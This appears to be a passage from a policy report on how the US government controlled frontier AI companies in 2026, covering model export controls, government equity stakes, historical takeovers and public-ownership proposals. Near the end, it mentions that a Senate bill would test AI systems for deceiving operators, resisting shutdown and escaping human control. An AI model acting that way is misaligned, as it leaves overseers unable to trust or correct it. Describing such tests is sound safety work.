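On this view, each kind of control has levels. With customers, for example, a government might first ask a company to list them, then require the company to vet them, then approve them one by one, and finally distribute the technology itself. The administration briefly reached the third level with GPT-5.6, when it approved customers one by one. It also required a license for Fable when the product was already on sale. But it gained almost no control over development. Officials got no board seats from these episodes and no veto over what a company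 trained next.

The events of 2026 therefore support the thesis about which tools the government uses, but they are weaker evidence that its interventions are steadily escalating. The two strongest interventions ended within weeks, and in September Trump accepted a voluntary accord. Hoefer suggests that control might grow anyway, because each order to a single company becomes a precedent, and enough precedents begin to work like a rule that nobody debated. A company preparing a powerful model in 2027 will remember what happened to Fable, even though the controls on it are gone.

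Some critics of the improvised approach want more government control. Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that private companies should not decide alone who gets models like Mythos, but he objects to officials deciding without a law or clear thresholds. Platformer warns that an administration could use its power over releases to punish companies for models it considers "woke", or to extract favors. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic makes that worry more credible.

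### The reply

The administration's defenders can argue that most of this is ordinary government business. Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and the military has more reason than most to be careful about its software. The June order lets companies refuse. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House denied it was conducting oversight of AI models.

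A compulsory license would not amount to nationalization either. Drug companies need federal approval to sell a new medicine in the United States, but they choose their own research and keep their profits, and people still regard them as private companies.

This answers the word "nationalization" well but Ball's "licensing" less well, because the disclaimer in the order covers only powers that someone might read into the order's section on frontier models. The disclaimer does not stop the government from demanding a license under another law, as Lutnick did ten days later. Given that record, a company cannot treat a friendly request from the administration as it would one from any other customer.

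The procurement argument also covers only part of the Pentagon dispute. The government had the right to end its $200 million contract with Anthropic. Barring every contractor from using Claude in Pentagon work goes further, but it still concerns the government's own purchases, and one court has upheld it. The threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act was not procurement in the ordinary sense.

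"Soft nationalization" is a fair name for the 18 days of export controls and for the period when officials approved OpenAI's customers. For the year as a whole, "informal licensing" is more accurate, because the government sometimes decided when and to whom a company could sell a finished model but left other decisions to the company.

### Control without a wish to own

None of the measures used in these episodes transfers ownership, and the officials who used them gave unrelated reasons, citing hackers, foreign spies and military needs. Officials also worked against one another. Some were removing Anthropic's products while others sought more access, and the president's promise not to require licenses lasted ten days. These episodes don't look like a coordinated plan to take over the industry.

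These episodes show that the government would gain little security by owning these companies. It took two of the most advanced AI models off the market in an evening with a single letter, at no cost to the Treasury. Officials who can do that have less need to spend a trillion dollars on ownership. But if courts reject the new reading of export law, or the full D.C. Circuit overturns the remaining label, a future administration might seek firmer control, which shares with enough votes would provide.

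The government can also use pressure to obtain shares, as Trump says he did with Intel. He had similar leverage over Anthropic in June. The export controls began a week after his remarks aboard Air Force One, and while they lasted, they blocked paying customers from using Anthropic's best models. If he had badly wanted a stake, that was the time to ask for one. Yet in July both Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake.

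The timing at OpenAI looks more suspicious, because reports that the company was discussing a 5 percent stake for the government appeared by July 2, within about a week of officials approving the first customers for GPT-5.6. No known evidence connects the two, and Altman reportedly pitched the idea of donated shares more than a year before the request to hold back the model.

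## What earlier takeovers and stakes show

Since June 2025 the Trump administration has acquired or announced stakes in 41 companies, none of them a frontier AI developer. In the best-documented deals, the company needed money or permission from the government, and the government got too few votes to run it.

### From grants to shares at Intel

The Intel deal of August 2025, Trump's favorite example, turned subsidies that the government had already promised into shares. Intel had largely missed the AI boom and needed cash for new factories. The Biden administration had awarded it up to $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, but would pay most of it only as Intel reached milestones such as finishing construction. Intel had received $2.2 billion when Trump turned his attention to the company:

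1. On August 7, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies.
2. On August 11, Tan met Trump in the Oval Office. Trump later said he had suggested that the United States should get 10 percent of Intel, and that Tan had replied, "I would consider that."
3. On August 18, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation".
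4. On August 22, Intel signed the agreement. Five days later it received $5.7 billion and issued the first shares.

Hindustan Times' *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump* describes the Oval Office meeting as a truce that required concessions from Intel. Shapiro's words come from Intel's notes of the call, which a shareholder cites in a lawsuit against the directors, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. In the same notes, Shapiro says the board could refuse, but that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. Intel's lawyers dispute the shareholder's account and say the deal benefited both sides. Intel did get its money sooner and with fewer conditions, but it was hardly bargaining freely, because the president had called for its chief executive to resign two weeks earlier.

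Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), Intel agreed to issue the government about 433.3 million shares, a 9.9 percent stake, for $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 each. The government received 274.6 million shares at the closing. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, and Intel releases them as it receives payments under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. If some of those payments never come, the government gets half of the remaining shares at no charge, and the rest are void.

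Trump announced that the country now "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", but the agreement gives the government very little control. The Commerce Department must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would breach the agreement, hinder Intel in carrying it out, or damage the company's relationship with the government. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, according to Intel's press release. In practice the votes protect Intel's management, because the government would normally have to oppose an investor's attempt to replace the directors.

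The government also received a warrant that may affect Intel's decisions more than the votes do. It lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes the chips, falls below 51 percent. At the December 1, 2026 share price, the government would gain about $10 billion from using the warrant, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's board therefore has a strong reason not to sell the factories before the warrant expires in 2030.

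In exchange, the government gave up conditions on what Intel had to build. It dropped the construction milestones for the $5.7 billion, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*. It also gave up its right to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or to share in the profits from it. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) notes that grants come with conditions that these shares lack. The original grant was arguably the stronger tool for a government that mainly wanted factories built.

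The stake has been a very good investment, though its value has swung widely. Press reports put it at about $36 billion in April 2026. According to *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column hostile to the deal, it reached $61.7 billion on June 30 and was down to $27.1 billion on December 1. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) dates the peak to June 22 and puts the value at about $24 billion on November 6. The peak is well above the $44 billion that Axios' percentage implied for early July, so Trump's boast that month of a $60 or $70 billion profit was less inflated than it seemed.

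These valuations count all the shares in escrow, though Intel released only about 24 million of them in the first nine months of 2026. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) records the sale of about 242 million new shares in August at $95 each, which would dilute the government's full holding to roughly 8 percent of the company.

Since late August 2026 the agreement has allowed the government to sell its Intel shares through large public offerings, but taxpayers have not yet received the gain that Trump celebrates. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, doubts that the government will sell, because private investors would take a sale as a signal to sell too. Lincicome works at the Cato Institute, which opposes government ownership on principle, but the warning is reasonable.

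### Other stakes of the second term

The administration has no standard deal. It has taken ordinary shares, warrants, preferred stock and a veto, depending on what it had to offer.

| Company | Form | Size | Price | Votes | What the government gave in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials (rare earths), July 2025 | Convertible preferred stock and a warrant | About 15 percent, if the Pentagon converts the stock and uses the warrant | $400 million | Preferred stock normally has none until its owner converts it | The cash, a $150 million loan, a minimum price for ten years and guaranteed sales of magnets |
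| U.S. Steel, June 2025 | Golden share | One share | Nothing | Vetoes over nearly a dozen kinds of decisions, and the choice of one director | Permission for Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company |
| Lithium Americas, 2025 | Warrants | 5 percent of the company and 5 percent of its Nevada mine | No new cash | None until the government uses the warrants | More time to repay a federal loan |
| Chip and quantum computing companies, 2026 | Shares, many still under letters of intent | About 2 percent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries; other stakes vary | $2 billion for nine companies in May, $874 million for seven in July | Depend on the final contracts | The same money, as CHIPS Act funding |

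The shares were a small part of the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its main product, according to The Northern Miner's *MP Materials lands $400M Pentagon deal*. Lincicome says this was well above the market price. Within days, the government became MP's shareholder, lender and guarantor, so the company has good reason to listen to the Pentagon even if the Pentagon holds few votes.

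The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government a great deal of power over the company but no money. President Biden had blocked Nippon Steel's purchase on national security grounds, and Trump allowed it on condition that the government receive this share. Nippon wanted the government's influence to end after three or four years, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's team insisted that it be permanent, according to The Spokesman-Review. In *Letter of November 20, 2025* (Trump, 2025), the president describes himself as the share's holder and says its purpose is to oversee the company and keep its American plants running. The Pentagon may be using this kind of share again. *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (Smitson, 2026) compares a new stake in a tungsten company to a golden share.

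The number of stakes has grown quickly. Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*, counted 12 companies in February. The Cato Institute's total was about 20 in June, 31 in August and 41 by the start of December. CBS News uses the last figure in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, but "owns" is too strong for many of them. Only 15 of the 41 deals had closed and four had partly closed, according to Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. The other 22 were still announcements, and some closed deals gave the government only warrants.

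Cato leaves out investments by the government's development bank because Congress authorized those in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* includes them, and in July it counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. By either count, taking small stakes has become routine for this administration, so a similar stake in an AI company would fit the pattern.

### Two attempts to get a majority

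In April 2026, while The Atlantic was asking what would happen if America nationalized AI, Trump was trying to have the government buy Spirit Airlines, which was bankrupt. Officials spent weeks discussing a $500 million rescue that would have given the government the overwhelming majority of the airline's shares. Trump said he was interested "if we can get it at the right price" and planned to sell at a profit once oil prices fell.

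*Inside Spirit Airlines’ failed ‘Hail Mary’ to the Trump administration* (Klein, 2026) reports that the plan failed. Several senior officials objected to putting money into a company with a poor record. Someone suggested using the Defense Production Act, but the Pentagon rejected the idea. Officials never found a source for the $500 million, and the airline shut down.

Trump evidently has no fixed objection to the government owning most of a company. But the failed Spirit purchase makes a secret plan to nationalize AI less likely. Reporters learned which officials favored the purchase, who opposed it and why it collapsed. Reporters covering AI policy in the same weeks found nothing comparable, even though an AI takeover would have cost thousands of times more.

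A second case is a reason for caution about that inference. In July 2026 Lutnick tried to get 51 percent of Pure Lithium, a private battery startup, according to a Reuters investigation that the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* recounts. The company offered 9.9 percent, but its lawyers wrote that the Commerce Department was "fixed on 51%". They feared the deal would ruin the company's chances of raising private money. Pure Lithium refused, and the public heard about it only months later, after Reuters obtained the lawyers' memo. A demand on an AI company could also have stayed private, though many more reporters cover OpenAI than Pure Lithium.

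### Have officials used stakes to direct companies?

The administration has used a golden share to overrule a company at least once. In 2025 it stopped U.S. Steel from ending production at an aging plant in Illinois, as Lincicome notes. The workers there benefited, but Nippon Steel had to bear the cost of a plant its subsidiary had wanted to idle. The government had paid nothing for the golden share and owned no meaningful part of the company.

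The evidence from Intel is more ambiguous. In August 2025, while Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was seeking tariff relief, Trump and Lutnick reportedly urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. In June 2026 Trump announced a deal between the two companies, which reportedly surprised Intel's own executives. Nvidia and SpaceX have also announced partnerships with Intel, reportedly under White House pressure. In these cases officials used tariffs and access to the president to push other companies to help Intel, rather than using the government's votes as a shareholder. They might have done the same if the government had owned no shares, since the pressure on Apple began around the time of the government's deal with Intel or before it.

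However, ownership gives officials a reason to favor the company. An AI developer that the government partly owned might get easier access to federal contracts or electricity, and its rivals would have grounds to complain. The president's investments make the problem worse. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to Fortune. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets.

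### Railroads, banks and General Motors

Older American takeovers went much further than the Intel deal, but all of them were temporary.

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, because freight trains were badly backed up on the way to the eastern ports. A 1916 law let him do this in wartime, while Truman had no such authority when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The owners kept their property, and Congress guaranteed them payments based on their earnings before the takeover. Federal managers pooled freight cars and terminals, which helped clear the lines. But wages and other costs rose faster than the rates the government charged, and the Treasury lost roughly $1 billion. Railroad unions wanted permanent public ownership, but Congress refused and returned the lines to private management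 in March 1920.

During the Depression, the government bought shares on a far larger scale than Trump has. Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, to rescue the banking system, and by the mid-1930s it owned stakes in about half of the country's banks, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. It sometimes used its power as a shareholder. When it invested in Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, it insisted on a new chairman. Most banks bought their shares back as they recovered. A Senate inquiry in the early 1950s found favoritism in the lender's later loans to businesses, and Congress closed the agency.

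General Motors is the closest modern case of actual nationalization. The company went bankrupt in June 2009, and the Treasury, which put in about $50 billion in all, received 61 percent of the new company. Officials had already forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and they chose most of the new board. President Barack Obama said he had no interest in running GM, and his administration mostly left decisions about cars to its managers. But members of Congress pressed GM to keep dealerships open, and Representative Barney Frank persuaded it to delay closing a warehouse in Massachusetts.

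GM was profitable again by 2010. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having recovered about $39 billion, which was more than $10 billion less than taxpayers had put in. Supporters of the rescue think this was a low price for avoiding a collapse of the car industry in a deep recession. The government was able to restructure GM largely because private lenders would not finance the company.

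GM recovered and the railroads moved the army's freight, so these cases don't support a general rule that the government runs companies badly. They do suggest that government ownership brings political pressure, even when a president tries to stay out of the business. They also suggest that full control has required a war or a collapse, money or authority from Congress, and an expectation that the government would eventually leave. Most of Trump's stakes have no exit date. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037, but it does not mention AI developers.

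### Why AI companies are harder to bargain with

Most companies that gave the Trump administration shares were in a weak position. Intel needed cash. Lithium Americas wanted easier terms on a $2.26 billion federal loan, and Halaly reports in *Feds secure stake in Nevada lithium mine* that a White House official told Reuters "there's no such thing as free money". AIG was in an even weaker position in 2008, when it faced bankruptcy.

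The leading AI companies can raise money without the government. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026, about three times the value of all 30 deals that the Council on Foreign Relations had counted by July. Even Intel could have turned down the government's money if the offer had come a year later, because it raised about $23 billion by selling shares in August 2026. The administration could still offer an AI company cash, but it would need an enormous amount to get more than a small stake.

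Offering permission is a more promising way for the government to get a stake. Trilogy Metals, a mining company, gave the government a stake in return for approval of a road to its Alaskan project, according to a Bloomberg report that Cato cites. AI companies need approvals for power plants, data centers and some foreign sales, and the export controls of June 2026 showed that the government can stop a product overnight. Even wealthy AI companies might therefore give up a small stake, though they can also afford to fight in court, as Anthropic has done.

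Nvidia, the chip company Trump praises most, is a useful comparison because it is rich, successful and heavily dependent on export licenses. Trump told CNBC on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake in it but worried about legal problems such as insider trading, according to CBS News. Semafor reported on December 1 that he was still considering one. More than a year after the Intel deal, he had not reached an agreement for a stake in Nvidia.

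A golden share would suit a president who wanted to control an AI company but could not afford to buy it. It would cost nothing, and it could work even at Anthropic, where buying shares on the market would not bring control. But the company would have to agree to rewrite its charter. U.S. Steel agreed because it wanted to sell itself to a foreign buyer and the president could block the sale. No frontier AI company is known to be seeking such a sale.

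A majority stake would become much more likely if investors stopped funding one of these companies. OpenAI is the most exposed, because it is missing its revenue targets and still depends on private funding rounds. If it ran short of cash, the government could demand far more than 5 percent, as it did with AIG and GM. A rescue would cost far more than the $500 million that officials could not find for Spirit, so Congress would probably have to approve it.

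## The written proposals for public ownership

The Trump administration has published no plan for the government to own part of an AI company. The written proposals come from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few senators. Only one proposal, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, would give the government enough votes to take control.

In the table, "open" means nobody has settled the point. Reporters learned about the ideas of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from anonymous sources, and no document sets those ideas out.

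| Proposal | Size of stake | Could a company refuse? | Votes and board seats | Who manages the shares | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April 2026 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Citizens, directly |
| OpenAI's reported offer, July 2026 | 5 percent of OpenAI and of each major rival | Yes | Open | A government fund, with its managers open | The public, by a route still open |
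| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50 percent | No | Full votes, and as many seats as they can win | A commission of seven | The public, if Congress appropriates the money |
| Anthropic's capital accounts, June 2026 | Open | Open | Open | Open | The account holders |
| Bessent's idea, June 2026 | Open | Probably | Open | Open | Children with Trump Accounts |
| Lutnick's idea, June 2026 | Open | Probably | Open | A type of sovereign wealth fund | Open |
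| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | None | Not the testing it requires | None | Nobody | Nobody |

### OpenAI's fund and its 5 percent

OpenAI's twelve-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", published in the same month as the nationalization reports, calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. According to the passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would hold "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt the technology, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The passage does not give the fund's size or mention votes.

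It also leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from, as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* points out. Some later accounts named a source. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) describes the April paper as proposing that AI companies pool donated shares, but the paper's passage on the fund doesn't mention donations. The paper also favors higher taxes on capital gains and on companies' returns from AI. If Congress filled the fund with tax money, OpenAI might not have to give up any shares.

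Gardels recounts an earlier, more specific proposal by Sam Altman to tax companies above a certain value at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own almost 5 percent of each company after two years, about 22 percent after ten and half after 28. Within about two years, its holding in Altman's company would have exceeded the stake the company reportedly offered in 2026, and the tax would have been compulsory.

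The 5 percent offer became public on July 2, when the Financial Times reported it, citing two people familiar with the talks. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Altman suggested Washington hold 5 percent stakes in the leading American developers through a single government vehicle. The report named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the talks were very preliminary.

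OpenAI understandably wanted its rivals to match the gift. If it alone gave away 5 percent, its investors would bear a cost that Anthropic's did not, and it might have to offer new investors better terms. Matching gifts from every leading company would remove that disadvantage. The condition also made the offer safe to make, since OpenAI could say it was willing while knowing that the others probably were not. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had already been unenthusiastic about government stakes in June, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026).

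OpenAI would donate the shares, so the government would not have to pay $42.6 billion for them. The Next Web lists what remained unsettled: where the shares would be held, whether they would carry votes, who would run the fund, and whether OpenAI would have to renegotiate its nonprofit foundation's control of the company. Even if the shares carried votes, the government could not choose a single director with 5 percent of the ordinary votes, because the foundation alone appoints OpenAI's board.

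Investors could not easily find out how seriously OpenAI took these proposals. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to buyers, which could include a plan to give away part of the company or the chance that the government takes it over. But OpenAI had filed its listing papers confidentially, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. Under US rules, it does not have to publish them until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Even then, a warning about nationalization would be weak evidence that it was likely, because lawyers include remote risks to protect the company from lawsuits.

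By early December neither of OpenAI's ideas had led to a known agreement. OpenAI still describes the April paper's proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page introducing them, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August it awarded grants to 14 outside projects that build on the paper, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grants total $1 million in cash, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. One of the projects, at a think tank in Brussels, will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other ways to spread ownership, with results due in 2027.

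### Sanders's 50 percent

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, which would then own half of the company. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, which is only partly accurate, because whenever the company later issued shares, including shares for its employees, it would have to give the government an equal number. A company that sold ten new shares to pay for chips would have to create twenty. The government's half could never shrink, and the other owners' part would shrink twice as fast as it does now. This would be especially expensive for OpenAI, which depends on selling new shares to investors.

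The bill covers far more than the frontier AI companies. It applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or large AI models. The threshold for a large model is 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, a level the best models reached in 2023. Nvidia would have to hand over half of its AI chip business, and Amazon half of its AI data centers.

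Companies with other lines of business would have to split up within 90 days. Google would have to separate its AI business from search and advertising, and SpaceX would have to separate xAI from its rockets. For comparison, AT&T took about two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in 1982. The tax would fall due at the deadline even if a company had not finished splitting. The bill would also bar an AI company from being "held by" an entity in any other line of business. Read literally, this would force Amazon to give up its shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft to give up its roughly 27 percent of OpenAI.

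A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors to each board as those votes allowed. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do this even where it hurt the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission could not use its votes to coordinate the behavior of competing companies. It would have to publish how it voted at least every three months.

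The commission would have half of the votes, just short of a majority. At a company with many small investors, that would nearly always be enough, because some other shareholders would not vote. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60 percent instead of 50, which would give the government outright control.

The bill would give the government a share of control over Anthropic that it could not get by buying shares on the market. It would take half of every class of stock, including the Class F share and the Class T stock that keep control with the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and would override any company charter that conflicts with it. The government would receive a second Class F share and half of the Class T stock, matching the founders' votes in the first class and the trust's in the second. Neither side could then choose a board majority alone, and the bill has no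 rule for breaking a tie.

This comes close to nationalization, and Sanders wants control as much as money. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says the American people must have "the ability to slow it down". Trump has never given that as a reason for public stakes, and in September he promised the government would not hinder the industry.

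The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from seven lists, four from the Senate majority leader and three from the Speaker of the House. At most four commissioners could belong to one party. A president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has recently given presidents more power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which may weaken that protection. If a president could replace commissioners at will, he would have great influence over half the votes at every large AI company in the country.

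The bill's introduction suggests that the industry supports a fund of this kind and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters. OpenAI did propose a fund. But the idea that the bill attributes to Anthropic comes from a collection of outside proposals, which Anthropic published with a note that they did not necessarily represent its own positions. Musk had called for the government to send people checks, which does not require it to own anything.

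U.S. Senate records list the bill as S. 4825, introduced on June 18, 2026. Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Sanders could reintroduce it once Democrats control both chambers, but Trump could veto it, and many Democrats might balk at taking half of Nvidia's AI business.

### A public fund or private accounts

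Bessent and Lutnick disagreed about where the government should put any shares it received. According to Mueller's sources, Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, and Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, are investment accounts for children. The Treasury puts $1,000 into the account of each American child born from 2025 through 2028.

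The government would own the shares held by Lutnick's fund, and officials could, at least in principle, vote them. Under Bessent's plan, the shares or the money from them would belong to millions of children. Washington would keep no stake, so the plan would barely count as government ownership.

Trump Accounts cannot hold OpenAI shares under current law, because their money must go into low-cost funds that track an index of mostly American stocks. Congress would have to change that rule, or the government would have to sell any donated shares and deposit the cash. Through index funds, the accounts already give children small stakes in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia without any donation from the companies, and will do the same for Anthropic and SpaceX as they join the indexes.

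A sovereign wealth fund faces a different obstacle, concern about the national debt. Mueller reports that administration officials gave up on the general idea of a fund in 2025 because of it. Countries such as Norway filled their funds with oil revenue they did not need to spend. The US government borrows heavily, so it could use any donated shares to reduce its debt instead. Lutnick had also discussed a "national and economic security fund" to hold investments that Japan and South Korea promised in trade deals, so he may have had a wider purpose in mind than AI.

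A person familiar with the talks told Mueller that Altman had first imagined combining the two designs in a hybrid of Trump Accounts and the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. The administration had not chosen between the designs in June and had announced no choice by early December.

Anthropic's proposal is closer to Bessent's. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends making the federal accounts for children permanent and extending them to adults. The extension would start with young people entering the workforce and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually cover everyone of working age. Account holders could withdraw money to retrain, move or get a professional license. Anthropic also recommends that policymakers find more ways to fund the accounts, "including with equity in AI companies".

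Anthropic does not say how much equity, whose it should be, or whether companies would have to give it. In the framework, it promises only in general terms that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", without committing to a number of shares. It also admits that accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, so it wants to start them now, while unemployment is around 5 percent.

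The framework sorts its other ideas by how bad unemployment becomes. A sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI appears only in the worst case, in which unemployment passes its historical peaks. Anthropic lists the fund there with other options, such as a universal basic income and levies on AI use, and says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. At around 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would support government regulation of how fast companies replace workers with AI, as long as the rules applied to every firm. Such rules would intrude much further on how a company is run than a 5 percent government stake would.

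As of December the framework was still only a company's recommendation, and it does not offer the government any of Anthropic's own shares.

### What the stakes would be worth to each person

In the table below, "once" means the government sells the whole stake at the stated value and divides the money among 340 million residents. The last column shows what each person would receive if a fund kept the stake and paid out 4 percent of its value every year.

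| Stake | Total value | Per person, once | Per person, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI at $852 billion (March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 50 percent of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $625 billion | $1,840 | $74 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together | $239 billion | $700 | $28 |
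| 50 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together | $2.4 trillion | $7,000 | $280 |
| Sanders's estimate for his fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

The rows with SpaceX include the value of its rockets and satellites but leave out Google and Meta, whose AI work has no separate price. Each additional trillion dollars of company value would add about $147 a person to the value of a 5 percent stake, or $6 a year.

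The 5 percent stake that OpenAI reportedly offered to give would therefore provide each person with about enough to buy one inexpensive lunch a year. The shares would be larger if the stake were divided only among the country's roughly 73 million children, as Bessent's preference might suggest. Each child would get about $860 at the November valuation, which would grow to about $2,900 if invested for 18 years at a 7 percent annual return.

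Sanders's office advertises a much larger sum, more than $1,000 a year for everyone. Five percent of a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person. But a fund that large requires AI businesses worth $14 trillion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together are worth about $4.8 trillion even at December's higher prices. Most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers, data centers and the AI divisions of large technology companies, but the press release gives no breakdown. It also uses market prices from before the tax, and investors would probably pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of its profits.

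Sanders cites Alaska as a model. Its fund holds over $89 billion, according to his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, almost six times as much per person as Sanders's fund would have. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, and was $1,000 in 2025.

### Why there may be no dividend

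A share of a company brings in cash only if the company pays dividends or the owner sells the share. Companies normally pay dividends out of profits, but a company that spends more than it earns has no profits and needs investors' money to cover its costs. OpenAI still depends on private funding rounds.

OpenAI could legally pay a dividend from money investors had put in, but it would then have to raise the same amount again to pay for computing. Shareholders with the same kind of share also receive the same dividend per share, so to pay the government 4 percent of the value of the government's stake, or $2.5 billion a year, OpenAI would have to pay all its shareholders a total of $50 billion. That is about as much as its annualized revenue at the end of November.

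Even a profitable AI company may prefer to spend its profits on the next model. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time". The companies could agree to issue special shares with a guaranteed dividend, but none of the known proposals mentions this.

A fund could instead sell some of its shares each year. If it sold 4 percent a year, it would have about two thirds left after ten years. This would work well if the share price rose quickly, since the remaining shares might be worth more than the original stake. In a slump, the fund would have to sell more shares to pay the same amount. OpenAI is still private, so the fund would have to find buyers itself until the company lists.

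OpenAI's April paper partly avoids the problem, because a diversified fund would receive dividends from ordinary companies. But a fund that started with only donated AI shares would have to sell many of them to diversify. The funds in the April paper and the July offer therefore differ more than OpenAI's similar language suggests.

Sanders's bill has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It authorizes Congress to appropriate 5 percent of the fund's value each year, but Congress would still have to vote for the money, so this is weaker than the guarantee described in his press release. The bill also bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. If the companies paid no dividends and the commission chose not to sell, the fund would have no money to distribute. The commission could use its votes to push for dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research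 and data centers. Sanders might accept that, since he wants to be able to slow AI down.

### The order to study nationalization

The phrase "potential nationalization" comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025, seven months before The Atlantic mentioned Senate bills of this kind. The bill would create a Department of Energy program to test the most powerful AI systems for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving their operators or resisting a shutdown.

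The last of the program's eight tasks would require the department to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage the development of artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The department could recommend nationalization to Congress, but the bill gives nobody the power to carry it out and provides no money for it.

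The rest of the bill would change more for the companies than this clause would. Developers of any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part in the program and, if the department asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. No existing law clearly lets the government demand the weights. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would total $365 million over a year, less than 1 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, so the release ban would be the stronger threat.

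The bill requires a developer to cooperate with the tests before releasing a model but does not require the model to pass them, so it does not create a licensing system. The department would have 360 days to recommend permanent rules, which could include licenses, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

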